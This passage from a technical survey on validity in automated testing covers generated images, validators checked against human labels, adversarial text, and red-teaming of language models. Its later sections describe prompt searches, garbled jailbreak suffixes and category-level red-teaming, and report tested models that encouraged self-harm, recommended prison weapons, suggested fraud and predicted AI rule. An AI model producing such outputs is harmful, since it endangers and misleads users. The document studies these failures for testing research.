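HyNeA and GIFTbench do equally well on success rate, but people checking the labels rule out more than half of GIFTbench's apparent failures. The human study was small, with 20 usable responses covering 20 images each from HyNeA and Mimicry but only four from GIFTbench. The researchers also replaced Mimicry's objectives with their own to make the comparison even, which may not have suited Mimicry.

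HyNeA also loosens the definition of *V* because it changes the generator's behavior for every test. The valid set is no longer just what the original diffusion model can generate. Its limits now depend on the pixel penalty and the size of each weight update, and larger updates visibly degraded the images.

The cleanest comparison between latent search and direct search comes from speech. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, used a text-to-speech model that represents each phoneme, or unit of sound, by 512 numbers. For each phoneme, their search chooses a weight *κ* between 0 and 1 and mixes in that much noise:

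*h*′ = (1 − *κ*)*h* + *κ* · noise.

A sentence of 30 phonemes therefore needs 30 weights instead of 15,360 numbers. For comparison, the team ran the same evolutionary search with the same goals but mixed the noise directly into the sound wave.

On 100 sentences, the latent search changed the transcript of a small version of the speech recogniser Whisper 98% of the time, and the sound-wave search did so 99% of the time. Counting failures alone would show almost no difference between the two searches, but their sound quality differed widely. When ten listeners rated the sound quality of a sample from 1 to 5, the latent search scored 4.81 and the sound-wave search 1.24. Unaltered synthetic speech scored 4.92.

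This still doesn't show that the speech kept its label. Any change in the transcript counted as a success, and the listeners rated how clear and meaningful the speech was but didn't write down what they heard. In one test, the recogniser turned "season" into "Caesar" and "hikes" into "Heiks". Wilbrand Peña and colleagues judge that the audio had barely changed for a human listener. But the search alters phonemes, so a listener might also have heard "Caesar", in which case the recogniser was right.

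### Does the generator draw what can occur?

A learned generator can make the same two errors as a hand-built one, drawing nonsense and leaving out real inputs.

A single generator that covers several classes will unavoidably produce some nonsense. With an ordinary decoder, a small step in latent space makes a small change in the image, so a path from a 3 to an 8 has to pass through shapes that are not clearly either. Stutz and colleagues avoid these paths by training a separate generator for each class. This helps only as far as each generator has learned its class. Song and colleagues told their generator which class to draw, yet against the weaker of the two certified classifiers, people rejected more than half of its supposed 1s. Keeping the classes apart also excludes real inputs that are ambiguous, such as a hurried stroke that could be a 1 or a 7. Evaluators need such inputs to test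 whether a system reports doubt when it should.

A latent shift can also produce a perfectly clear image with a different correct answer. To exclude this, Stutz and colleagues accept an altered image *x*′ as a failure only if its original label *y* is still the most probable one:

*p*(*y* | *x*′) > *p*(*y*′ | *x*′) for every other label *y*′.

This is the right condition, but nobody knows the true probabilities, so testers need a substitute. Stutz and colleagues cut the limit *η* from 0.3 to 0.1 when they used one generator for all classes, but some characters still turned into others. A distance limit fails here for the same reason *ε* failed for loan applications. Having people check the failures works better but costs more. Some testers instead measure how well an autoencoder reproduces each image, but these scores do not always agree with human judgement.

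The generator's omissions are harder to notice. It learns mostly from common cases, so it tends to miss rare ones, where a system trained on similar data is likely to be weakest. Truncation makes this worse because it pulls every image towards the average, losing the unusual ones first.

Defenders of learned generators can reply that a generator does more than repeat its training data. If it has learned colour and vehicle type as separate coordinates, it can draw a blue truck after seeing only red trucks and blue cars. CIT4DNN, a 2024 tool by Dola and colleagues, systematically covers combinations of latent coordinates, including rare ones. A generator can also learn from broader data than the tested system did. For driving scenes, Weissl and colleagues used a general image model that others had further trained on real roads, and it may have kept some knowledge of objects that rarely appear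 there. These replies are reasonable for new combinations of familiar features, but they don't help much with an object that none of the training images contained.

The generator and the tested system may also fail on the same inputs. Song and colleagues' search favours images that its auxiliary classifier classifies correctly. If that classifier and the tested one both misclassify the same odd-looking digit, the search will move away from it and miss a real failure. Song and colleagues assumed that the two classifiers' errors were largely unrelated. In their results, most valid images that fooled one network did not fool others, which fits that assumption. But this is weak evidence, because the search had already selected images that a second classifier could classify correctly.

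Two of the 2026 methods have a more direct version of this problem, because they use the tested system to decide which starting images are valid. Merabishvili and colleagues keep a starting image only if the tested classifier assigns it the intended class with high confidence. HyNeA's experiments on ImageNet and driving scenes also discard a starting image if the tested system doesn't find the intended object in it. If a classifier misses every white dog in snow, images of such dogs never enter the search, and the test doesn't count these misses as failures.

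Independent information reduces the risk. Song and colleagues trained their generator on test images that the classifiers had never seen. Stutz and colleagues used a dataset of fonts whose manifold came from known transformations. Latent robustness still rose as test error fell, so a learned generator's blind spots cannot explain that result. If the tested system screens the starting images, an evaluator can show people a sample of the rejected ones. Any that people recognise as the intended class are valid inputs on which the system failed or was unsure.

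## How well do automatic validity checks agree with people?

A search can return thousands of failures, more than people can easily look through, so testers often let a program decide which ones are valid. A common kind of image validator uses an autoencoder, such as a VAE, to compress and rebuild each image. The validator works in four steps:

1. Train the autoencoder on the same images that the tested system learned from.
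2. Run each test image through it.
3. Measure how much the rebuilt image differs from the original.
4. Reject the test image if the difference is above a threshold.

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct handwritten digits will usually make a poor copy of a shoe. It is hard to decide how poor the copy must be before the validator rejects the image.

Dola and colleagues set the threshold for their validator, DAIV, using a second, unrelated dataset. For MNIST digits, they used pictures of clothing, and for photographs of house numbers, they used CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They tried many thresholds and kept the one with the best F-measure, a score that is high only when false rejections and false acceptances are both rare. This worked well on ordinary images. DAIV falsely rejected 0.3% of real digits and falsely accepted 1.42% of the clothing pictures.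 For house numbers, the rates were 2.4% and 6.19%.

SelfOracle, which other researchers designed for self-driving cars, doesn't need a second dataset. It fits a probability distribution to the autoencoder's errors on the training images, and the tester chooses how often it may reject a normal image. If the tester chooses 1%, the threshold is the error that only 1% of the distribution exceeds. This limits false rejections, but the tester still doesn't know how often SelfOracle accepts invalid images.

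### Validators and people on the same images

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement, using images from five tools. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations search inside a learned generator, and DeepJanus redraws digits as curves. Each tool made 100 digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures that fooled a classifier, except that DeepJanus could not draw ImageNet pictures. The intended label was "5" for the digits and house numbers and "pizza" for the ImageNet pictures.

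The researchers paid 220 online workers to label the images or say that no label fitted. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded it if the two disagreed about its validity. The researchers set SelfOracle's false-alarm rate to 0.01%. The last column gives the share of valid images that still had the intended label, according to people.

| Images | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Kept their label |
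|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| Digits, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| Digits, SINVAD | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Digits, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| Digits, DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers, DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| House numbers, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| House numbers, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
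| House numbers, Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet, DeepXplore | 100% | 100% | 90% | 94% |
| ImageNet, DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| ImageNet, SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%. A validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often, on 88% of images when averaged the same way, because people accepted most of them.

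People rejected 95 images as invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of these, all of them house numbers from DeepJanus, but it also rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's house numbers that people considered valid. It accepted the remaining 66 invalid images, including all 65 from the other four tools. DAIV rejected only 10 of those 65.

DeepJanus draws house numbers as black-and-white outlines. People could still read most of them, but the autoencoders copied them badly because they look so unlike the colour photographs in the training data. DAIV also misjudged DLFuzz's digits, which have faint noise in the background, where real MNIST images are completely black. Dola and colleagues used DAIV for their earlier estimate that 42% of generated tests were invalid, so that figure is probably too high if "valid" means recognisable.

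ImageNet caused the opposite error. Its photographs contain so many textures that the autoencoders learned to copy almost anything, including SINVAD pictures that people saw as incoherent patchworks. A second dataset, of celebrity faces, didn't help DAIV because its autoencoder also copied many of the faces well.

Neither validator checks whether an image has kept its label. People recognised 90% of SINVAD's house numbers as digits, but only 9% of those still looked like a 5. Across the five tools, an average of 38% of valid house numbers kept their label. For the rest, the classifier may have been right even though its answer was counted as wrong.

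Some of these percentages are based on very few images. The two judges disagreed about ten of SINVAD's ImageNet pictures, so the 60% is 6 out of the remaining 10, and the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. The researchers also discarded 134 of the 500 house numbers. These were probably the most ambiguous images, which are likely to be hard for a validator too, so the true agreement may be lower than 78%.

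### Asking people about the uncertain cases

Ghobari and colleagues worked with a company that inspects power grids to build HiL-TV, a validator that combines automatic checks with human labels. It compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, including pixel differences and an autoencoder's error. HiL-TV trains a small classifier on images that people have already labelled, then uses it to classify the rest. It accepts the confident classifications, sends a random batch of the other images to a person, retrains the classifier and repeats until no images are left.

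| Dataset | Human labelling for 96% accuracy | Human labelling for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Company's power-grid images | 19.5% of images | 43.0% |
| Public set based on CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 82.1% |

These accuracies count every human label as correct, so at the 96% level HiL-TV was wrong on about 5% of the company images it judged without help and about 8% of the public ones. In a separate comparison on images outside the training set, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy. Even without requests for help, combining several measures was 15% more accurate on average than using an autoencoder's error alone.

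HiL-TV can also learn to check label preservation. The company's experts rejected altered pictures that hid a fault or added one, and the classifier trained on their decisions. But HiL-TV needs an original image to compare against, so it can't judge an image that a generator made from scratch. Two trained labellers disagreed on about 13% of the images, and the researchers discarded those images. The labellers' agreement score (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

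A small human study may find no significant difference between ratings of real and altered images either because the altered ones look real or because the study had too few participants to detect the difference. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, recommend an equivalence test instead. Participants rate photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and an attack passes only if there is good evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by less than 0.2. The procedure also screens out people who are colour-blind or not paying attention.

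The team tested six attacks with 346 participants, each of whom rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs. Every attack failed. Images altered by AdvPP, the least noticeable attack, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. Images altered by NCF, which recolours parts of a picture, averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for the real photographs. These ratings measure realism, so they don't show that the images were unrecognisable.

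Automatic judges were least accurate on the images for which testers most needed them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly rated 95.8% of the real photographs and 94.7% of NCF's images, but only 29.5% of AdvPP's. NCF ranked best of the six methods on a combined score from eight standard measures of image quality and variety, although people found its changes the most obvious.

Later work has used several models as a jury. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a Gemini model accepted 99.4% of real images and 43.8% of altered ones. This could mean that the model is good at spotting fakes or that it rejects many good images, and the study had no human ratings to check which.

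### Why a probable image can be invalid

Another kind of validator learns how probable each image is and rejects the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly. They trained several types of model on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, and the models rated images of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 images. One model needed an average of 3.464 bits per colour value to encode a new CIFAR-10 image but only 2.389 for a house number, and fewer bits mean a higher probability.

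The same effect can occur with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. Yet nobody would expect to see it. Sequences with about 60 heads are typical because there are so many of them. A validator that rejects only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads.

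Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula that explains when this happens. If *P* is the distribution of real data, *Q* the distribution of foreign data and *p* the model, then

average log *p* on *P* − average log *p* on *Q* = *D*(*Q*‖*p*) − *D*(*P*‖*p*) + *H*(*Q*) − *H*(*P*).

Here *D* measures how far the model is from a distribution, and *H* is entropy, which measures how varied the data are. For a perfect model of the coin and a foreign source that always gives heads, the result is 0.737 − 0 + 0 − 0.971, or −0.234 bits per toss. The negative sign means the foreign data score higher, even though the model is perfect. House numbers are less varied than CIFAR-10 photographs, so they can score higher in the same way.

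Researchers have proposed many corrections since. Some subtract a measure of how simple the image is, such as how well it compresses. Others compare the image's probability under two models, or reject images whose probability is either unusually high or low. Kim and Yoon compared several of these with their own method, SPEM. The table gives the chance that a random real image scores better than a random foreign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

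| Score | Real CIFAR-10, foreign house numbers | Real CIFAR-10, foreign faces | Real digits, foreign clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Corrected for simplicity | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Compared with a second model | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.087 |
| Typical probability | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Similarity alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

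The older corrections work on the house numbers but do badly on at least one other pair. SPEM compares each image with stored real ones, using a network already trained on ImageNet, and adds more noise to the less similar images before calculating their probability. Most of its success seems to come from the similarity comparison, which does at least as well by itself in these tests.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also got good results with a pretrained network. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers, but the problem largely disappeared when they modelled a classifier's internal features instead. The choice of network matters a lot. With ImageNet as the real data, the average score was 0.93 using features from the network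 DINOv2 but only 0.64 using features from another network, MAE.

Dola and colleagues knew about this failure and chose digits and house numbers because models trained on those datasets don't have it. A tester with more varied training images therefore can't assume that DAIV's error rates will be as low.

### Correcting for the validator's errors

If a tester knows how often a validator makes each kind of error, they can estimate how many failures are truly valid. Suppose the validator accepts a share *a* of the failures that a search reports. It accepts valid inputs at rate *s* and invalid ones at rate *f*, and the true valid share is *v*. Then

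*a* = *s* · *v* + *f* · (1 − *v*), which gives *v* = (*a* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models that grade answers. With *a* = 0.84, *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40, the true valid share is 0.44/0.55, or 80%. Of 1,000 reported failures, 800 are valid, and the validator accepts 760 of them. It also accepts 80 of the 200 invalid ones, for a total of 840.

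The estimate becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Across all of Riccio and Tonella's images, SelfOracle accepted 87% of the valid ones and 69% of the invalid ones. With a gap that small, an error of 3 percentage points in *a* changes the estimate by about 17 points. Having too few labelled invalid examples also makes the estimate unreliable. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three such labels for one dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

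The formula also assumes that *s* and *f* are the same for the search's results as for the inputs on which the tester measured them. This assumption failed badly for DeepXplore's digits. DAIV accepted 28 (30%) of the 93 digits on which the human judges agreed, made up of all 18 invalid digits and only 10 of the 75 valid ones. With DAIV's error rates on ordinary images, the formula gives an estimate that 29% of the 93 were valid, but people accepted 81%.

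### Searches that exploit the validator

High acceptance is even weaker evidence of validity when the search uses the validator's score, which DeepXplore did not. Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that each step pushed toward images that the classifier got wrong and the autoencoder scored as valid. The modified search kept only images that passed DAIV's threshold. It produced 5.6 times as many accepted digits as DeepXplore and 1.6 times as many accepted house numbers.

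This is useful if DAIV's judgement is right, but the same autoencoder guided the search and measured its success, so the acceptance rate was 100% by design. Putting that rate into the formula with DAIV's ordinary error rates for digits gives a valid share of 100.3%, which is impossible.

A search can get an invalid image past a validator without using the validator's score if it tries enough images. If each invalid image has an independent chance *f* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With DAIV's false acceptance rate of 1.42% for clothing, this is 76% after 100 attempts and 99% after 300. The search returns only images that pass, so every invalid image it returns is a false acceptance.

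The attempts in a real search are related, so they may all fail together, but the search can also find a weakness and keep using it. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), one detector trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.947 at telling house numbers from real data, on the same scale as the table above. When the researchers made the house numbers 1.8 times as bright, the score fell to 0.312. A search that can change brightness could easily find this weakness.

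In the earlier example, suppose that searching against the validator raises *f* from 0.40 to 0.80, while *s* stays at 0.95. If the acceptance rate is still 84%, only 0.04/0.15, or 27%, of the failures are valid. A tester who still used the old value of *f* would report 80%.

Human checks can similarly mislead if people look at the wrong sample. In *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and diffusion models to alter photographs, people found that 299 of 300 randomly chosen images had kept their label, but they considered only 82.7% of the images that the tested classifier got wrong to be valid. Images whose labels have changed are more common among the failures because a classifier that labels such an image correctly is marked wrong against the original label.

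Testers can keep a second validator out of the search and use it only on the results, but this helps only if the two validators make different errors. DAIV and SelfOracle both use autoencoders trained on the same data, and both accepted all four of the SINVAD pictures from ImageNet that people rejected. It is safer to have people label a random sample of the failures that passed the validator at the end of the search. If they accept 60 out of 100, the tester can estimate that about 60% of those failures are valid without knowing *s* or *f*.

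## Which texts and prompts are fair tests of a language model?

A small change to a few pixels in an image can go unnoticed, but a reader comparing two texts can see that a word has changed. Researchers testing text classifiers therefore needed other criteria for deciding which altered texts were fair tests. Morris, Lifland and colleagues sorted the criteria researchers had tried into four types of constraint, using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as the original text to alter.

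| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "summer's" becomes "winter's" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "compare" becomes "compares" |
| Overlap | Most of the characters stay the same | Heavy misspelling, such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

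*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) says that the choice among these depends on the attacker. A student who wants to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while a pirated document, like the cropped boxing match, only has to keep its content. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label too, but replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer for a program that sorts texts into Modern and Early Modern English.

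### A synonym swap that changes the meaning

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. One of them, TextFooler, starts with the words that matter most to the classifier. It represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and looks for replacements whose vectors point in a similar direction. The measure is cosine similarity:

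cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. TextFooler accepted any replacement with a similarity of at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees.

One film review in the tests praised "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But a critic who calls a film baffling and sappy probably didn't like it, so "negative" is now the better answer.

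People rated whether such changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum of 4. They used further human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 between words (an angle of about 26 degrees) and 0.98 between whole sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The table shows how often TextFooler then succeeded against BERT, a language model from 2018.

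| Test set | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, the same task with more varied texts | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Nearly all of the drop came from the limits on meaning. Removing the grammar checker raised success by less than two percentage points on every test set, while removing the limit on word similarity brought it back above 50% on all five.

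The limits had also distorted a comparison between the two attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack because it accepted worse synonyms, not because its search was better. Under identical limits, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better on the film-review sentences (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones), although it needed many more queries.

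### Same label, different meaning

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because strict limits also reject good synonyms, and a text can lose part of its meaning without changing its label.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge whether short reviews were positive or negative. Some reviews were original, and others had been altered by one of nine attacks that replace words, including TextFooler. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones.

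Some of those mismatches are ordinary reading mistakes, since people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. If they misread altered reviews equally often, the correction formula for imperfect validators gives

(0.7186 − 0.1122) / (0.8878 − 0.1122) = 0.78,

so about 78% of the altered reviews kept their label. The true share may be higher, because participants found the altered reviews less clear and probably misread them more often.

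People gave the expected label to 55.4% of the reviews altered by the BAE and CLARE attacks, which is close to guessing. They did so for 85.9% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly different from the originals. So although TextFooler often changes what a review says, according to the ratings in the 2020 study, it seldom changes whether the review is favourable. For a system that only sorts reviews into positive and negative, preserving the label seems to be the right requirement, and the stricter limits probably excluded many valid failures. The stricter limits make more sense for a translation system, which has to get the whole meaning right.

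Participants also judged 60.33% of the altered reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural texts are a minor threat wherever people read them, because a phishing email or a fake news story has to convince its reader. This is plausible, but the survey probably overstates how suspicious readers are. Participants knew that a program had altered some of the texts, and half of the first ten they saw were altered, whereas someone skimming an inbox isn't looking for swapped words. The survey also covered only English reviews of up to 50 words. If only a model reads the text, as with the travel claims, it doesn't matter whether people would find the wording odd. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves say that the criteria should follow from the threat model.

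### What is a failing prompt evidence of?

Starting from a labelled text became less natural with chat models, because users can type anything and most prompts have no single correct answer to preserve. Testers began to generate whole prompts instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote fluent questions for another, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. This method found tens of thousands of such replies without anyone writing the questions by hand.

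Other searches do not require fluent text. The Science News article *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes how researchers probed models mathematically and found mostly unintelligible strings of characters that make chatbots misbehave when added to the end of a prompt.

A garbled string that makes a model fail is good evidence that a determined attacker can succeed, but almost no evidence that ordinary users will see the failure. A fluent prompt may not be better evidence about ordinary users, because even a natural 40-word question may never be asked again in the same words. If the model fails only on that wording, the failure will affect hardly anyone.

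A test of resistance to attack should therefore include meaningless strings, while a test of ordinary use needs some model of what people type.

### Scoring how natural a prompt is

A language model can supply a rough one. It gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole prompt. Longer prompts are always less probable, so testers usually average over the *T* tokens, which gives the perplexity:

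perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) · Σ log *p*(*xₜ* | *x*₁, …, *xₜ*₋₁)).

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of 1 in 10, the prompt's perplexity is 10. Random tokens have a far higher perplexity, so a validator can reject prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold.

Many real prompts are also hard to predict. A model trained mostly on English will assign low probability to Estonian text. Source code, error messages and part numbers contain strings that no model could predict, and typing errors break familiar words into rare pieces. A strict threshold for predictability wrongly rejects all of these, so the test would leave out the people whose messages the system may handle worst.

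Averaging adds another problem. Suppose ordinary tokens have a probability of 1 in 10, surprising tokens have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the threshold is 20.

| Prompt | Perplexity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary tokens | 10 | Accept |
| A 5-token question with one token garbled by a typing error | 63 | Reject |
| 200 ordinary tokens followed by 10 nonsense tokens | 16 | Accept |

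The validator rejects the genuine question and accepts the nonsense. Scoring each short stretch of a prompt would catch the nonsense, but it would also give more weight to a typo in a long message. A prompt can also have very low perplexity without being normal. For example, one word repeated a hundred times is easy to predict.

### Searching among plausible prompts

A search can also treat naturalness as a matter of degree, preferring likely prompts without setting a cut-off. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained "investigator" models that take a target behaviour, such as a particular harmful response, and write prompts that might lead to it. The investigator tries to imitate a probability distribution over prompts *x* given the behaviour *b*. By Bayes' rule,

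*p*(*x* | *b*) ∝ *p*(*b* | *x*) · *p*(*x*).

The first factor is how often the prompt produces the behaviour, and the second is how common the prompt is. Suppose an everyday question has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and causes the behaviour 10% of the time, while a string of nonsense has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and always causes it. The question is 10³⁰ times as probable under this distribution. How realistic this result is depends on how realistic the model that supplies *p*(*x*) is.

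Training began with a reverse model, which predicts a prompt from a response. Reinforcement learning then rewarded prompts that made the behaviour more likely, and a further objective encouraged varied prompts so that the investigator would not keep repeating one successful strategy.

Rare behaviours make such training difficult. If a prompt causes the behaviour once in 25,000 responses, a thousand responses will usually contain no example, so they won't show whether a new wording is any better. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, addressed this with its propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a written description. Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a separate proposal model supplies responses to score, which gives the search a smoother signal.

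The basic mathematics is easiest to see for a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the tested model's probability of writing response *y* to prompt *x*, and let *q* be a proposal model that writes only responses showing the behaviour. Then

log *P*(behaviour | *x*) ≥ average over *y* from *q* of [log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*y* | *x*)].

Suppose *q* writes two bad responses equally often, and the tested model would write them with probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.00001. The behaviour's true probability is at least their sum, 0.00004. The formula gives a lower bound of about 0.000035 without waiting for the tested model to write either response. If a new wording makes the bad responses slightly more likely, the bound rises, so it can guide the search.

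According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used the bound to train agents that write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some of these ordinary-seeming prompts led models to encourage self-harm. The bound covers only how often a given prompt causes the behaviour, not how often people send that prompt.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes Transluce's more recent catalogue of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, all from single user prompts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The team grouped similar prompts and sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, which ranged from 1% of the time to nearly always.

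These searches exploited the automatic judge as well as the tested models, and a natural prompt is no use as a test if the judge is wrong about the response. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as a recommendation of self-harm, and the search found responses that gave this advice. People then labelled the search results, and a language model revised the judge's instructions until the judge's verdicts matched those labels.

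Wording can matter even when a prompt looks ordinary. A model called Inkling made a sexual advance in reply to someone asking how to clean grout. The question reads naturally, but the writer also mentions being "a total mess" and "getting so dirty". A tester would have to try many other phrasings to find out whether people with dirty tiles are likely to get this reply.

### Searching for failing categories

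In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) included those other ways of asking in the search. Their method, developed in a research programme run by Anthropic, searches for categories of user messages instead of individual prompts. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles."

To keep the categories and messages realistic, the team first built two generators:

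1. They collected 1.4 million opening messages from public datasets. About 85% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two collections of conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each message in ten statements about its topic, tone, style and format.
3. They combined these statements into categories of one to four statements each.
4. They trained a category generator to write categories like these, and a query generator to write messages that fit a given category.

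The models were supposed to follow 12 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. A reward model trained for each principle gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for how badly response *y* to message *x* breaks that principle.

A search guided by this score alone often finds users who openly ask for bad behaviour. The team therefore trained a filter *f*(*x*) that gives higher scores to more innocent messages. With a threshold *τ*, the filtered score is

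*r*(*x*, *y*) if *f*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and a fixed minimum score otherwise.

A category's score is the average over 16 messages from the query generator. A low threshold allows malicious requests and a high one leaves only innocent ones, so the same search can be used for either kind of test.

The team used two search algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator to write higher-scoring categories. It leaves the query generator unchanged, so the search can choose what the messages are about but can't adjust their exact wording. Query-category iteration (QCI) trains nothing and repeats four steps:

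1. Keep the five messages that have produced the worst responses so far.
2. Ask a language model what they have in common, and make its answer the new category.
3. Write new messages using only some of the category's statements, along with messages from random categories.
4. Score the responses and update the five.

If messages about prison life keep scoring highly without the request for a numbered list, that request will tend to drop out of the category.

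Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with random categories, allowing each method 102,400 messages per run. Both algorithms found worse behaviour than random sampling in all 12 combinations of four models and three principles. CRL had the higher average in seven and QCI in five, and QCI improved faster when the budget was small. This comparison left out the filter, so it counts violations of any kind, including ones the user asked for. For example, CRL's best category for abusive behaviour against GPT-4.1-Mini consisted of messages demanding insults, partly in Spanish.

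With the filter, the searches found failures that few testers would have thought to look for in models released in 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks when asked for prison survival tools. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested ideas such as insurance fraud when asked for businesses in the "grey market" for cars, meaning unofficial but legal trade. Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked for long-range technology timelines. Rahn and colleagues report that this prediction was far more likely when the request was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

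### Why a category is stronger evidence

If a deployed system receives *N* messages, the expected number of failures from a category *C* is

*N* · *P*(*C*) · *P*(failure | *C*).

One category was requests in Russian for a set number of bad things about Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its responses to new messages from this category. If one message in 100,000 belonged to this category, a service with ten million messages would receive about 100 of them, and about 29 of the responses would describe migrants as a problem. For a single exact prompt, *P*(*C*) is usually so small that the expected number of failures is close to zero even if the model fails every time.

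The 29% is only the last factor. Estimating the share of traffic is a separate problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) address a related one, estimating how often rare failures occur.

Developers can also learn more from a category than from a single prompt. When the team changed the language, the city, the source of the complaints or the request for a number, the failure rate fell each time, which shows that the failure depends on the combination. A search that rewards high failure rates will therefore tend to add details, but each detail makes the category rarer. Some of CRL's categories had ten or more details. If each detail independently excluded four messages in five, ten details would leave about one message in ten million. Real details overlap, so the share would be larger, but a narrow enough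 category is little better than a single prompt.

### What the category search can miss

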